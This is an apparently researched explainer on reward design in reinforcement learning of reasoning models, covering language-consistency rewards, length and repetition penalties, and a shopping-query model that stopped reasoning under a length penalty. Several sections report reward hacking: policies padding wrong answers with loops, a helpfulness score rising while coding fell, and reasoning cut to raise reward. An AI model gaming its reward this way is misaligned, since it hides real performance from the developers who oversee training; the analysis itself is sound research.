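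The ratio also doesn't depend on where the foreign words occur. Ten scattered technical terms lower the reward as much as ten consecutive words that contain the decisive step, though the second case is much worse for a reader who knows no Chinese. The reward covers only the chain of thought, so a final answer in the wrong language doesn't lower it.

The accuracy reward gives some protection against very short traces on hard problems, less on easy ones, and none on general prompts without a checkable answer. One version of the language reward in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* is given only if the response contains more than ten words outside formulas, to prevent short, empty responses in the right language. DeepSeek's formula has no such minimum, though DeepSeek does not describe any policy that exploited this.

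### The ablation on a 7B model

DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model it had fine-tuned on reasoning examples from the R1 project. It ran reinforcement learning with and without the reward. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The two runs performed comparably on a mathematics benchmark, and the run with the reward did slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek plots these results but doesn't state how much the coding score fell. It kept the reward, reasoning that people prefer more readable output.

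A single comparison is better evidence for the reward's effect on language consistency than for its effect on performance. Without the reward, consistency declined gradually during training, and other researchers have seen similar declines in other models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The slight gap on the coding benchmark could more easily be due to chance, because random sampling can make two runs of the same recipe score slightly differently. Only repeated runs would show how much of the gap came from the reward. For the same reason, the comparison could also have missed a small loss in mathematics.

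The ablation's result also may not apply to other models. DeepSeek's training examples were readable from the start, so the reward only had to maintain the model's habit of writing readably. DeepSeek also optimized R1 for English and Chinese, two languages in which models of this kind reason well. The loss in performance could be quite different for a model that drifts into English and has to be trained to reason in Thai.

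The full-size model's scores don't show how the language reward affected performance, because DeepSeek reports no full-size run without it. The finished R1 did worse than R1-Zero on some tests, with 78.8 against 88.1 on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and 71.5 against 75.8 on GPQA Diamond. The drop came when DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on readable examples, before it introduced the language reward. That intermediate model scored 58.0 and 66.1. The first stage of reinforcement learning, which included the language reward, raised those scores to 73.9 and 70.7, though they might have risen further without it.

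### The cost in languages the model knows less well

The Ukrainian experiment is the closest check on DeepSeek's result and uses nearly the same reward. The researchers added the share of Ukrainian words, weighted at 0.5, to the accuracy reward. They also tried several other ways to prevent the switch to English. All the scores are for Llama-3.2-3B on Ukrainian GSM8K.

| Training method | Accuracy | Words in Ukrainian |
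|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Adding the share of Ukrainian words, weighted 0.5 | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Adding 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discarding rollouts that are at least half English | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Sampling only from the likeliest words (top-p of 0.8) | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Sampling at a lower temperature (0.8) | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Adding Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5% | 79.6% |

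The policy trained with the share reward scored 8.4 points lower than the one trained on accuracy alone. It still improved on the untrained model's 53.8% by 8.7 points in Ukrainian, about half of what the accuracy-only policy gained by switching to English.

Judging by the table, the lower scores are probably due to the model being worse at reasoning in Ukrainian, whichever method keeps it in that language, rather than to the language reward. Only two of the six methods reward language, yet all six ended between 62.1% and 65.6%. If the language reward had damaged training, the methods without it should have scored much higher. The two sampling methods instead make unusual rollouts rarer, so the policy is less likely to produce English. The paper ranks the language reward above these sampling methods, but the figures show no clear advantage for it.

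The language reward lowers accuracy very little when the model would have stayed in the target language anyway. When the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Korean GSM8K alone, it still responded mostly in Korean. Adding the language reward to its training raised the share of Korean words in its answers to Korean general-knowledge questions from 71.6% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 31.0%. This resembles DeepSeek's ablation, in which the model also used mostly the target language from the start.

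The largest drop in performance comes from a stricter reward. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. A rollout scores −1, even if its answer is correct, unless a program detects only the question's language in both its reasoning and its answer. A rollout that passes this check scores 0 for a wrong answer and at least 1 for a correct one. A correct answer can earn up to 1 more if its intermediate results match those of an English solution by the same model, as judged by a larger language model.

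Their ablation on the 1.5B model shows the effect of the gate alone. With neither the gate nor the bonus for matching English solutions, average accuracy in the five languages was 50.0%, but no response stayed in the language of its question. With only the gate, 99.2% of responses stayed in that language, but accuracy was 18.3 points lower, at 31.7%. Adding the bonus raised accuracy to 35.6%, and a second round of training raised it to 42.7%.

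Zhang, Liang and colleagues conclude that their method almost overcomes the trade-off, because their gated models beat the original models while reasoning in the user's language. The smaller gated model scored 42.5% against the original's 34.8%, and the larger scored 61.7% against 58.6%. But the original models had no reinforcement learning of this kind. Accuracy-only training reached 50.0% and 65.9% after one round, while the gated models needed two rounds to reach their best scores, so the method reduced the trade-off but did not remove it.

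They also tried a milder reward, modelled on the bonus that Mistral used for Magistral. It gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right language. With the accuracy reward alone, the 7B model used none of the five languages. With the milder reward, it used four of them but did not use Korean, which created an unplanned experiment.

| Language of the question | Accuracy, accuracy reward only | Accuracy with the bonus | Responses wholly in that language with the bonus |
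|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 65.2% | 66.9% | 0% |
| Portuguese | 66.8% | 61.5% | 99.1% |
| French | 65.7% | 57.9% | 99.5% |
| Thai | 65.8% | 50.0% | 90.2% |
| Japanese | 66.1% | 47.0% | 91.2% |

Accuracy fell in the four languages that the policy adopted for its reasoning, but not in the one it did not adopt. The bonus was the same for all five languages, so the loss again seems to come from reasoning in a weaker language rather than from the extra reward itself.

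On the 1.5B model, the same bonus had no effect on consistency, which stayed at 0% in all five languages. A simple calculation shows why a small bonus can fail. Let p_E be the chance of a correct answer when the policy reasons in English and p_T the chance when it reasons in the user's language. If a is the reward for accuracy and b the reward for language, then the user's language pays better on average when

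a × p_T + b > a × p_E, or b/a > p_E − p_T

With weights of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for language, b/a is 0.11, so the language bonus outweighs the accuracy gap only if the gap is under 11 points. In the ablation, the 1.5B model's gap was about 18 points, and the model stayed in English. DeepSeek's reward has no coefficient, so b/a is 1 and the bonus outweighs any gap below 100 points.

The rule is only approximate. The 7B model's accuracy fell by 16 points in Thai and 19 in Japanese, so under the rule the bonus should have been too small to make it adopt either language, but it adopted both. One possible reason is that when the rollouts in a group are all correct or all wrong, the bonus alone determines the advantages, and GRPO magnifies it.

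All of these comparisons assume that the policy should settle on one language. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* suggests that varying the language during training can help. For each training question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced one response with no instruction about language and four in randomly chosen languages. The reward covered only accuracy and format. Compared with GRPO on English responses alone, this raised average accuracy from 73.0% to 75.9% on a multilingual set of grade-school problems, and from 57.1% to 60.5% on commonsense questions, which were not used in training.

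The trained model nevertheless ended up reasoning almost entirely in English, so the benefit came from the responses it tried during training. Removing the language instruction from all five responses did not reliably help. Compared with the mixture, it lowered accuracy on English problems by 7.6 points for the 7B model and raised it by 2.4 points for a 3B model. The experiment included no language reward, so it did not measure how one would affect accuracy. But a reward like DeepSeek's would give lower scores to many of the responses that made the mixture varied, unless it used the language requested in each prompt as the target.

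### Forcing a language without training for it

In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to control the language of reasoning without a reward. They began each chain of thought of an already trained model with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into the target language. The model then tends to continue in that language. They tested six models on mathematics and science questions in eleven languages. The results below are for the 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, first with an ordinary instruction to think in a given language and then with the forced opening.

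| Questions | Reasoning in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 46.3% to 97.9% | 25.5% to 17.0% |
| GPQA | 42.3% to 96.6% | 40.3% to 33.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 94.0% to 98.8% | 70.2% to 71.7% |

The forced opening lowered the model's score by 8.5 points on the competition problems but did not lower it on the grade-school ones. The model was already using the requested language on the grade-school problems, so the opening changed little there. Other models often lost more. For example, the score of Skywork-OR1-32B, another reasoning model, fell from 44.8% to 29.6% on the competition problems.

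A model that learned to reason mainly in English and Chinese has had no practice when a forced opening makes it reason in, say, Swahili. A language reward during training gives the model many updates in which to improve at reasoning in that language, so the losses from forced openings can't be used to estimate the losses from a reward. In *Think Natively*, the most effective prompting method got the 7B model to answer correctly and wholly in the user's language 17.6% of the time. One round of training with the gate and the matching bonus raised this to 57.0%.

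Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7B model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even 100 examples made the model better at thinking in the requested language, but accuracy still suffered.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* controlled language at an even lower level, during decoding (the process of choosing each next token). It compared ordinary decoding with decoding restricted to one language. On MATH-500, the unrestricted, mixed-language responses were more accurate by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict whether a language switch would help. Decoding guided by its predictions also gave better results than single-language responses.

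They conclude that mixing is a deliberate strategy. The experiment supports only a narrower claim, that switches help a model that has learned to make them. Blocking a switch as the model is about to make it could hurt its reasoning even if a model trained in one language from the start would reason just as well. The finding is still relevant to the design of DeepSeek's reward, which measures the proportion of words in the target language and so treats every switch alike, including any that help the reasoning.

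### The helpfulness reward that rose while coding fell

DeepSeek had more trouble with the helpfulness reward, which it also added to R1's training. As described earlier, the reward model's score kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

The two curves separated even though DeepSeek had taken precautions with the reward model. It trained the model on 66,000 pairs of responses. To decide which response was better, it had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and averaged the judgments. It kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the whole set, so that the reward model would not learn to favor long answers.

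DeepSeek calls the result reward hacking and suggests that systematic errors in the reward model can cause it. That is plausible, but the curves alone don't prove it. They would look the same if the policy had become more helpful with everyday requests and lost some programming skill in exchange. To distinguish the two explanations, DeepSeek would have to show that people did not prefer the responses that scored higher.

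In either case, DeepSeek limited the damage by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage. Over that whole stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. DeepSeek did not limit the language reward to the final steps in this way. A word count misses some cases, but these are easier to predict than the errors of a neural network that judges helpfulness.

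### Readable reasoning and reliable reasoning

DeepSeek's helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning behind it. The language reward acts on the reasoning directly, which is a concern for anyone who reads a chain of thought to learn how a model reached its answer. Unlike a reward for the answer alone, it gives the policy an incentive to change how its reasoning looks. Training can then change the text without changing the process that produces the answer, and the text may become a less reliable record of that process. The language reward is a mild example because it does not favor any particular content, and a guess or a shortcut can be disclosed in any language. In the reward's favor, Qi and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace helps users oversee a model only if it is in a language they understand, and a trace that changes language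 at a crucial step is hard for almost anyone to check. The experiments described here measure language and accuracy, so they cannot settle whether the reward makes reasoning less faithful. Translating the finished trace would avoid the training pressure, but readers would then depend on the translation being right.

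## Repetition penalties, and length rewards earned by repeating text

A language reward can keep a chain of thought in English without stopping the model from writing the same sentence repeatedly. The accuracy reward does little to prevent such loops, because a model that eventually leaves the loop and answers correctly still earns the full reward. It loses the reward only if it runs out of space first. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, added a length reward to keep chains of thought from growing out of control, but on hard problems the model learned to earn it by repeating itself.

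### A reward that paid for long wrong answers

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, then trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on 7,500 competition problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the chains of thought grew until many hit the 14,336-token limit. An output cut off at the limit usually contains no answer, so training accuracy fell, at one point almost to zero. The same happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

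Their remedy was a "cosine reward", which depends on both correctness and length. Correct answers earn more than wrong ones, and short correct answers earn more than long correct ones. Among wrong answers the order is reversed, so a long wrong answer loses less than a short one. The idea was to make the policy think for longer about problems it was likely to get wrong. With ℓ as the length of the output and L as the limit, the reward is

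R = r_L + ½ (r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πℓ/L))

where r_0 is the reward at zero length and r_L the reward at the limit. (The formula printed in the paper, read literally, swaps these endpoints. This version follows the paper's definitions of them.) For correct answers, the reward falls from 2 to 1 as the output grows. For wrong answers, it rises from −10 to 0. An output that reaches the limit scores −10 in either case.

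| Length as a share of the limit | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% | −10.00 | −10.00 |

The cosine reward made both response length and training accuracy more stable than the plain accuracy reward did, and benchmark scores improved. But it also let a policy raise its reward by padding wrong answers. A wrong answer at a quarter of the length limit scores −8.54. Solving the problem in the same length would raise that score by 10.39 points, while padding the wrong answer to just under the limit would raise it by 8.54, or 82% as much.

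The incentive to pad is stronger on harder problems. Let c stand for ½(1 + cos(πℓ/L)), which falls from 1 for an empty output to 0 at the limit. A correct answer earns 1 + c and a wrong one −10c. If the policy is right with probability p, its expected reward is

p(1 + c) − 10(1 − p)c = p + (11p − 10)c

The factor 11p − 10 is negative when p is below 10/11, so a policy that is right less than about 91% of the time gains by writing more, even if the extra text doesn't make a correct answer more likely. The maximum gain is 10 − 11p, which is 1.2 points on a problem the policy solves 80% of the time and 7.8 points on one it solves 20% of the time.

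That matches what Yeo and colleagues saw. When training accuracy was low, the cosine reward pushed length up more strongly and the model repeated itself more. The model also used the word "alternatively" less often as training went on, which they took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. This is a rough measure, because a model can change its approach without using that word.

### How the n-gram penalty works

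Yeo and colleagues responded with an n-gram penalty. A program scans the output and records every n-gram. When one occurs again, the program applies a fixed penalty to each token in the later copy. It penalizes a token only once, even if the token belongs to several overlapping repeats. The researchers set n to 40 and the penalty to −0.05 per token.

A smaller n makes the procedure easier to follow. Take n = 3, treat each word as one token, and ignore punctuation:

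So the sum is 77. So the sum is 77. So the sum is 77.

The passage has 15 words. The first repeated 3-gram is the "So the sum" that opens the second sentence, and every later 3-gram is also a repeat. The program therefore penalizes words 6 to 15, for a total of −0.5. With n = 40, the same passage receives no penalty because it is too short to contain a 40-gram. Eight copies of the sentence make exactly 40 words and still receive no penalty. The ninth copy completes a repeat of the first 40-gram, and the program penalizes 40 words at once, for a total of −2.

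Because the penalty applies to particular tokens, it can identify where the policy went wrong. GRPO would penalise the good reasoning before a loop along with the loop itself. Yeo and colleagues instead modified PPO so that each kind of reward has its own discount factor γ, which controls how far back the reward spreads. A token k places before a penalised one receives γ^k of the penalty. With γ at 0.99, a token 100 places earlier receives 37% of it, and one 500 places earlier receives less than 1%. With γ at 1, every earlier token receives the full penalty.

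They trained the model on the cosine reward with and without the penalty. The penalty improved benchmark scores and shortened chains of thought, though the paper plots this comparison without listing the scores. It does list scores for different discount factors, all from runs with the penalty. TheoremQA tests university-level theorems, and MMLU-Pro is a broad set of exam questions.

| Discount for correctness | Discount for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
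|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

How far back the repetition penalty spread made little difference. The three runs with full credit for correctness averaged 30.2, 31.3 and 29.9, too close to show which setting is best. The discount for correctness mattered much more. When it was 0.99, the early steps of a long solution received almost no credit for the correct answer at the end. The model finished below its starting point on every benchmark and gave up on approaches too quickly. A separate discount for repetition is useful mainly because it lets developers localise the penalty without also localising the accuracy reward.

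Localising the penalty also limits its size. With γ at 0.99, the penalties that follow any one token add up to at most 0.05/(1 − 0.99), or 5 points. A wrong answer can gain 8.54 points by growing from a quarter of the length limit to almost all of it, so a long loop could still score higher than stopping early. Fresh text of the same length would score higher than the loop, because it earns the same length reward with no penalty. The n-gram penalty thus removes the easiest way to produce a long answer but leaves the incentive to produce one.

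In another run, Yeo and colleagues rewarded long correct answers more than short ones. Length grew explosively even though the repetition penalty was active, and benchmark scores suffered because the model often failed to finish within the length limit. They noted that a stronger incentive for length required a stronger repetition penalty. A better fix might be to stop rewarding long wrong answers, but they did not try this in the comparison.

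After fine-tuning on long solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed when trained with the plain accuracy reward. When trained with both the cosine reward and the repetition penalty, its average over the four benchmarks rose from 47.3 to 49.7. Because this run used both terms, it does not show how much each contributed.

### When restating an equation counts as repetition

Correct reasoning repeats itself as well. In this solution to a pair of equations, the writer returns to both of them:

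x + y = 10 and x − y = 4. Adding gives 2x = 14, so x = 7. Since x + y = 10, y = 3. Check: x − y = 7 − 3 = 4.

If each word, number and symbol is one token, with "2x" counted as one, the solution has 39 tokens. With n = 3, the program penalizes nine of them, five in the second "x + y = 10" and four in "x − y =" after "Check". This is where the solution restates the equation that gives y and starts checking the answer. At −0.05 per token, the penalty would total −0.45, almost as much as for the three-sentence loop. A policy can avoid part of this penalty by leaving out the check.

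A repetition penalty based on short n-grams also penalises length indirectly. As an output grows, more of its later text repeats ordinary phrases such as "the value of", so even a chain of thought with no loops receives a larger penalty as it gets longer. Forty-token matches almost never arise by accident, though a model that copies out the whole problem or a long formula could still produce them.

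Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NPG-Muse*, designed a narrower test to spare valid reasoning. They fine-tuned models on solutions averaging more than 11,000 tokens, then trained them on hard graph problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of airports. The fine-tuned models' reasoning was severely redundant. The test subtracts 1 from the reward if a string of at least 20 characters occurs five times in a row. The table compares three rules on the two example passages, counting only copies after the first as repeats.

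| Rule | Looping passage | Solution to the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens in repeated 3-grams | 67% | 23% |
| Repeated 40-grams | Nothing until the ninth copy | Nothing |
| 20 or more characters, five times in a row | Nothing until about the tenth copy | Nothing |

The stricter rules don't catch short loops, but a short loop wastes little space and the policy may still recover from it. All three rules miss loops whose wording changes each time. The test in *NPG-Muse* would also miss otherwise identical sentences preceded by "attempt 1", "attempt 2" and so on, if the numbering interrupts the match.

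Wang and colleagues also kept the penalty small relative to the correctness reward. An optimal solution earns 2 points, and a valid but suboptimal one earns at most 0.5. The penalty for a loop is 1 point, so an optimal solution with a loop still ranks above a suboptimal one with the same format score.

### What a 3-gram penalty cost HAPO

*HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025) trains a model to reason more briefly by rewarding correct answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer it has found so far for the same problem. Huang and colleagues applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In one variant, they added a repetition penalty, which they borrowed from Yeo and colleagues but based on 3-grams. It subtracted the share of tokens that appeared in repeated 3-grams, with a weight of 1.0.

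| Benchmark | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it | Tokens without it | Tokens with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.1% | 73.6% | 661 | 404 |
| MATH-500 | 81.1% | 73.1% | 2,978 | 2,782 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.6% | 17.7% | 8,171 | 6,996 |

Accuracy fell by 5.5, 8.0 and 8.9 points. On AIME 2024, the model gave a third fewer correct answers. Shorter outputs alone are unlikely to explain the drops, since accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 8 points while length fell by only 7%.

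Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and suggest longer n-grams and a lower weight. Their reward formula supports this suspicion. Without the penalty, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. It earns 1 for accuracy plus a length reward of at least −0.7, for a total of at least 0.3, while a wrong answer earns at most 0. A correct answer's total falls to 0.3 once it is about 1.5 times as long as the shortest correct answer on record.

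With the repetition penalty, the reward no longer guarantees that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. Suppose repeated 3-grams contain half the tokens in a long correct answer but only a tenth of the tokens in a short wrong one. The correct answer then scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the wrong one −0.1, so GRPO favours the wrong answer.

A lower weight would make such reversals rarer but might not solve the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues sampled only two responses per problem. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better response an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference between them. If both are correct and equally long, the one that restates fewer equations gets the +1, even at a tiny weight. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect with their length reward. When they cut its weight from 1.0 to 0.1, average accuracy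 fell from 62.2% to 59.0% instead of rising, and they suspected that GRPO's normalisation was the reason. Longer n-grams look like the better remedy, because they leave most restated equations unpenalised.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Each result appears to come from a single training run, and the method is sensitive to other changes. For example, average accuracy fell by 6.3 points when the method compared each answer's length with the average of earlier correct answers instead of the shortest one, nearly as much as the 7.5 points lost with the repetition penalty. The comparison covers only accuracy and length, so it does not establish how many loops the penalty prevented.

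### A penalty that seemed to help

Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) had more success with a repetition penalty in *Time-R1*, where they trained a three-billion-parameter model to work out when news events happened. Their penalty is the largest of three: one for more than five identical words in a row, one for recurring phrases, and one for low n-gram diversity across the whole output. They subtract either this or a penalty for output over 900 tokens, whichever is larger, so they don't penalize a long loop twice.

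The total penalty cannot exceed 0.5, while accuracy is worth up to 1. For dating an event, the accuracy reward at its strict setting is e^(−0.1m), where m is the error in months, so it falls to 0.5 at about seven months. A perfectly dated answer with the maximum penalty therefore scores about the same as an unpenalized answer that is seven months off.

Liu and colleagues call the combined penalty "particularly effective" in their experiments and give an example of the repetitive reasoning it targets. Their model's average score over four tasks rose from 0.24 to about 0.65 during the first stage of training, which shows that a model can learn well under such a penalty. But they report no comparison run without it, so the results don't show how much the penalty contributed. The score also includes the penalty, so some of the gain could come from cleaner output rather than more accurate dates.

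The task may also have made the penalty less risky. Liu and colleagues' final model used about 130 tokens per response in the first stage, compared with an average of almost 4,000 for HAPO on mathematics. A short explanation of a date is unlikely to need to repeat an earlier equation, and it contains few n-grams for later text to match.

Developers can also discourage repetition without training, by changing how the model chooses its next token. Such a penalty typically lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, including the symbols of an equation the model needs to restate. Developers can switch the penalty off as soon as they see damage, whereas a model that has learned to skip checking its work needs more training to start again.

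### Loops too rare to penalise

A well-designed penalty still needs loops to act on. Suppose that a model falls into a loop in 0.5% of its outputs. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that is 5,000 broken answers. In training, however, the policy rarely produces an example. If d is the rate of the defect and G the number of rollouts per prompt, then

share of groups with at least one defect = 1 − (1 − d)^G

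With d at 0.005 and G at 16, about 7.7% of groups (1 − 0.995^16) contain at least one rollout that loops. The penalty has no effect in the other 92%.

| Defect rate | Groups of 2 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 83.2% | 97.2% |

When a rollout loops, the penalty's effect depends on the other rollouts in the group. If all 16 are correct and one of them loops, the penalty is the only difference in reward, and GRPO gives the looping rollout an advantage of −3.87. If eight are correct, eight are wrong, and one of the correct ones loses 0.1 for looping, its advantage is +0.82, compared with +1.02 for the other correct rollouts. The update still makes the loop more likely, but slightly less so than it would without the penalty.

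A larger penalty would reverse that result, but it would also increase the penalty for every false alarm, as in HAPO. The Chinese company Zhipu AI instead trained GLM-4.5 (2025) separately on prompts that were likely to trigger loops, mixed languages or bad formatting. If such prompts raise the rate of a defect from 0.5% to 20%, the share of groups of 16 that contain an example rises from 7.7% to 97.2% without a larger penalty.

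The choice of prompts matters as much as the penalty. A prompt is useless to GRPO if every rollout loops to the same degree or if none loops, so the most useful prompts trigger looping in some rollouts but not others. Developers also have to exclude prompts whose correct answers are repetitive, such as a request for a multiplication table. A 3-gram detector would flag these prompts as frequent triggers, and training on them would teach the policy to avoid repetition that users had asked for.

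## A length penalty that taught a model to stop reasoning

Unlike a repetition penalty, which targets one kind of wasted text, a length penalty applies to every token of reasoning, useful or not. A model can therefore minimize the penalty by not reasoning at all. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, compares six reward designs on one task, and the model stopped reasoning under one of them.

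### Predicting a shopper's next search

The model reads a record of what a shopper recently searched for, clicked on and bought, then predicts the shopper's next search query. In one example, the shopper has bought headlight bulbs for a Ford and searched for Ford Focus floor mats. The model writes its reasoning in one marked section and a single query in another. The team later uses the model to teach a smaller one that runs on phones, where long reasoning takes time and energy.

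Several queries can be reasonable for the same shopper, so a program can't check for a single right one. The team gives each query a quality score between 0 and 1. The score combines how well the query matches the shopper's actual next search, how well the shopping record supports it, and ratings from Qwen3-14B, a language model that isn't given the length of the reasoning. Some outputs count as hard failures whatever their score, such as an empty query, several queries at once, or a query with important details that the record doesn't support.

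Reasoning seems to help with this task, especially when the shopper's intent is unclear. When the team added written reasoning to the shopping record, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the actual query, rose by 0.023 for shoppers with an obvious intent and by 0.087 for those with several competing intents. These gains may be overstated because the team's published prompt for writing such reasoning includes the correct query. The team masked that query before the test, but the surrounding text could still hint at it.

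### What happened when length had a price

Every training run started from the same fine-tuned policy and used GRPO on the same prompts. The table gives the results at the end of training.

| Reward | Quality | Hard failures | Outputs with reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Quality minus an ungated length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
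| Penalty only on good queries, above a fixed allowance | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| The same, with an allowance for each prompt | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
| The same, with self-adjusting penalty strength | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
| Multiplied penalty with protected ranking | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

Training on quality alone produced better queries and fewer hard failures, but the reasoning grew from 52 to 62 tokens. Nothing in the reward discouraged the extra text.

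The next run subtracted a fixed penalty for length, whether or not the query was good. At first, quality reached 72.8%, almost matching the quality-only run, with a median of 6 reasoning tokens, about a tenth as many. As training continued, the share of outputs with any explicit reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%. Quality dropped to 64.8%, slightly below the baseline, and hard failures rose to 10.5%.

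The resulting queries still read well. The judge rated their expression at 0.806, higher than the 0.764 it gave the quality-only run. But it rated their grounding in the shopper's behavior at 0.388, compared with 0.762, and their logic at 0.398, compared with 0.744. The policy had learned to write plausible searches that had little to do with the shopper. The overall quality score doesn't reflect much of this damage, since it was only 0.7 points below the baseline. The judge's combined rating fell much further, from 0.640 to 0.475.

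Before the policy stopped reasoning completely, it went through a phase of writing a single token in the reasoning section. The team tested whether that token held a compressed thought. Replacing it with a shuffled one changed quality by only 0.23 points, but deleting it lowered quality by 11.08 points and raised hard failures by 15.53. The particular token didn't matter, but the policy needed some token there to move on to the query. Part of the later decline could come from losing this transition rather than from losing reasoning, but that is unlikely to be the main cause, since only 0.9% of the final outputs had format failures.

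### Why stopping early would have hidden the failure

At an early checkpoint, the ungated penalty scored 72.8% on quality with 6 reasoning tokens, while the design that eventually did best scored 68.8% with 42. A comparison at that point could easily have favored the ungated penalty, but by the end of training the other design led by almost 14 points of quality. The RecGPT-Mobile team therefore based its main comparison on the end of training, with every run trained for equally long.

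The early gains probably came from cutting useless text, such as restatements of the task. Once that text was gone, the penalty still rewarded further cuts, which removed useful steps. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports a similar progression under two other length penalties. Early in training, longer responses were less likely to be correct. That correlation weakened as training continued, and the policies moved from removing redundant reasoning towards reasoning too little.

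Recovery is also difficult once reasoning is rare. If 0.2% of rollouts contain reasoning, only about 3% of groups of 16 contain at least one such rollout. That rollout also receives a penalty that the other 15 don't, so it needs a clearly better query to get a higher total reward than they do.

A developer who stopped at the 6-token checkpoint might have had a fast policy with good average quality, but would not have known that the same reward would ruin a longer run. The average may also have hidden losses on ambiguous cases, where reasoning helps most. The report gives no hard-failure rate for that checkpoint.

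### Paying for brevity only when the query is good

The team's remedy was to charge for length only when a query was good enough. A rollout qualifies if its quality score passes a threshold and it has no hard failure. Each prompt gets an allowance B, set near the short end of the lengths of its qualifying rollouts. For a qualifying rollout with L reasoning tokens, the excess cost is

C = max(0, L − B) / B

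and the reward is

R = Q × exp(−λC)

where Q is the quality score and λ the strength of the penalty. A rollout that doesn't qualify receives Q with no adjustment for length, and a hard failure receives −1. Shortening the reasoning below the allowance earns nothing extra. The penalty applies only if the group contains at least two qualifying rollouts whose lengths differ meaningfully. During training, λ rises when qualifying rollouts exceed their allowances by more than a target amount and falls when they don't. The full rule also caps C and sets a minimum reward for qualifying rollouts.

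Suppose one rollout uses 40 reasoning tokens to produce a query with a quality of 0.80, and another uses 20. The table gives the rewards for both when the shorter rollout's query is worse and when it is equally good. The penalty is either ungated, at 0.01 per token, or gated, with a threshold of 0.70, an allowance of 20 tokens and a λ of 0.1.

| Quality of the 20-token rollout | Ungated reward, 40 tokens and 20 tokens | Gated reward, 40 tokens and 20 tokens |
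|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.40 and 0.45 | 0.80 and 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.72 and 0.80 |

Without the gate, the shorter rollout scores higher even when its query is worse, so GRPO reinforces it. With the gate, the rollout with the worse query doesn't qualify, so the group has no length penalty and the rollout with the better query scores higher. The shorter rollout scores higher only when its query is just as good, so the policy can no longer raise its reward by dropping the reasoning if that makes the query worse.

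The first gated design restored reasoning to 97.4% of outputs and raised quality to 74.0%. The same run also introduced the allowance, which by itself removes any reward for cutting the last few tokens. The team says the result proves that the quality gate is the essential safeguard, but a run with the allowance and no gate would have been needed to separate the two effects.

The final design has a similar problem, because it introduced two changes at once and the results don't show how much each contributed to the rise from 75.7% to 78.6%. One change was multiplication, and the other was a check that weakens the length penalty whenever it would reverse a clear difference in quality. The check is needed because multiplication alone can't guarantee that a clearly better query scores higher. With λ at 0.1, a query of quality 0.95 that uses four times its allowance scores 0.70 and ranks below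 a query of quality 0.75 that stays within its allowance.

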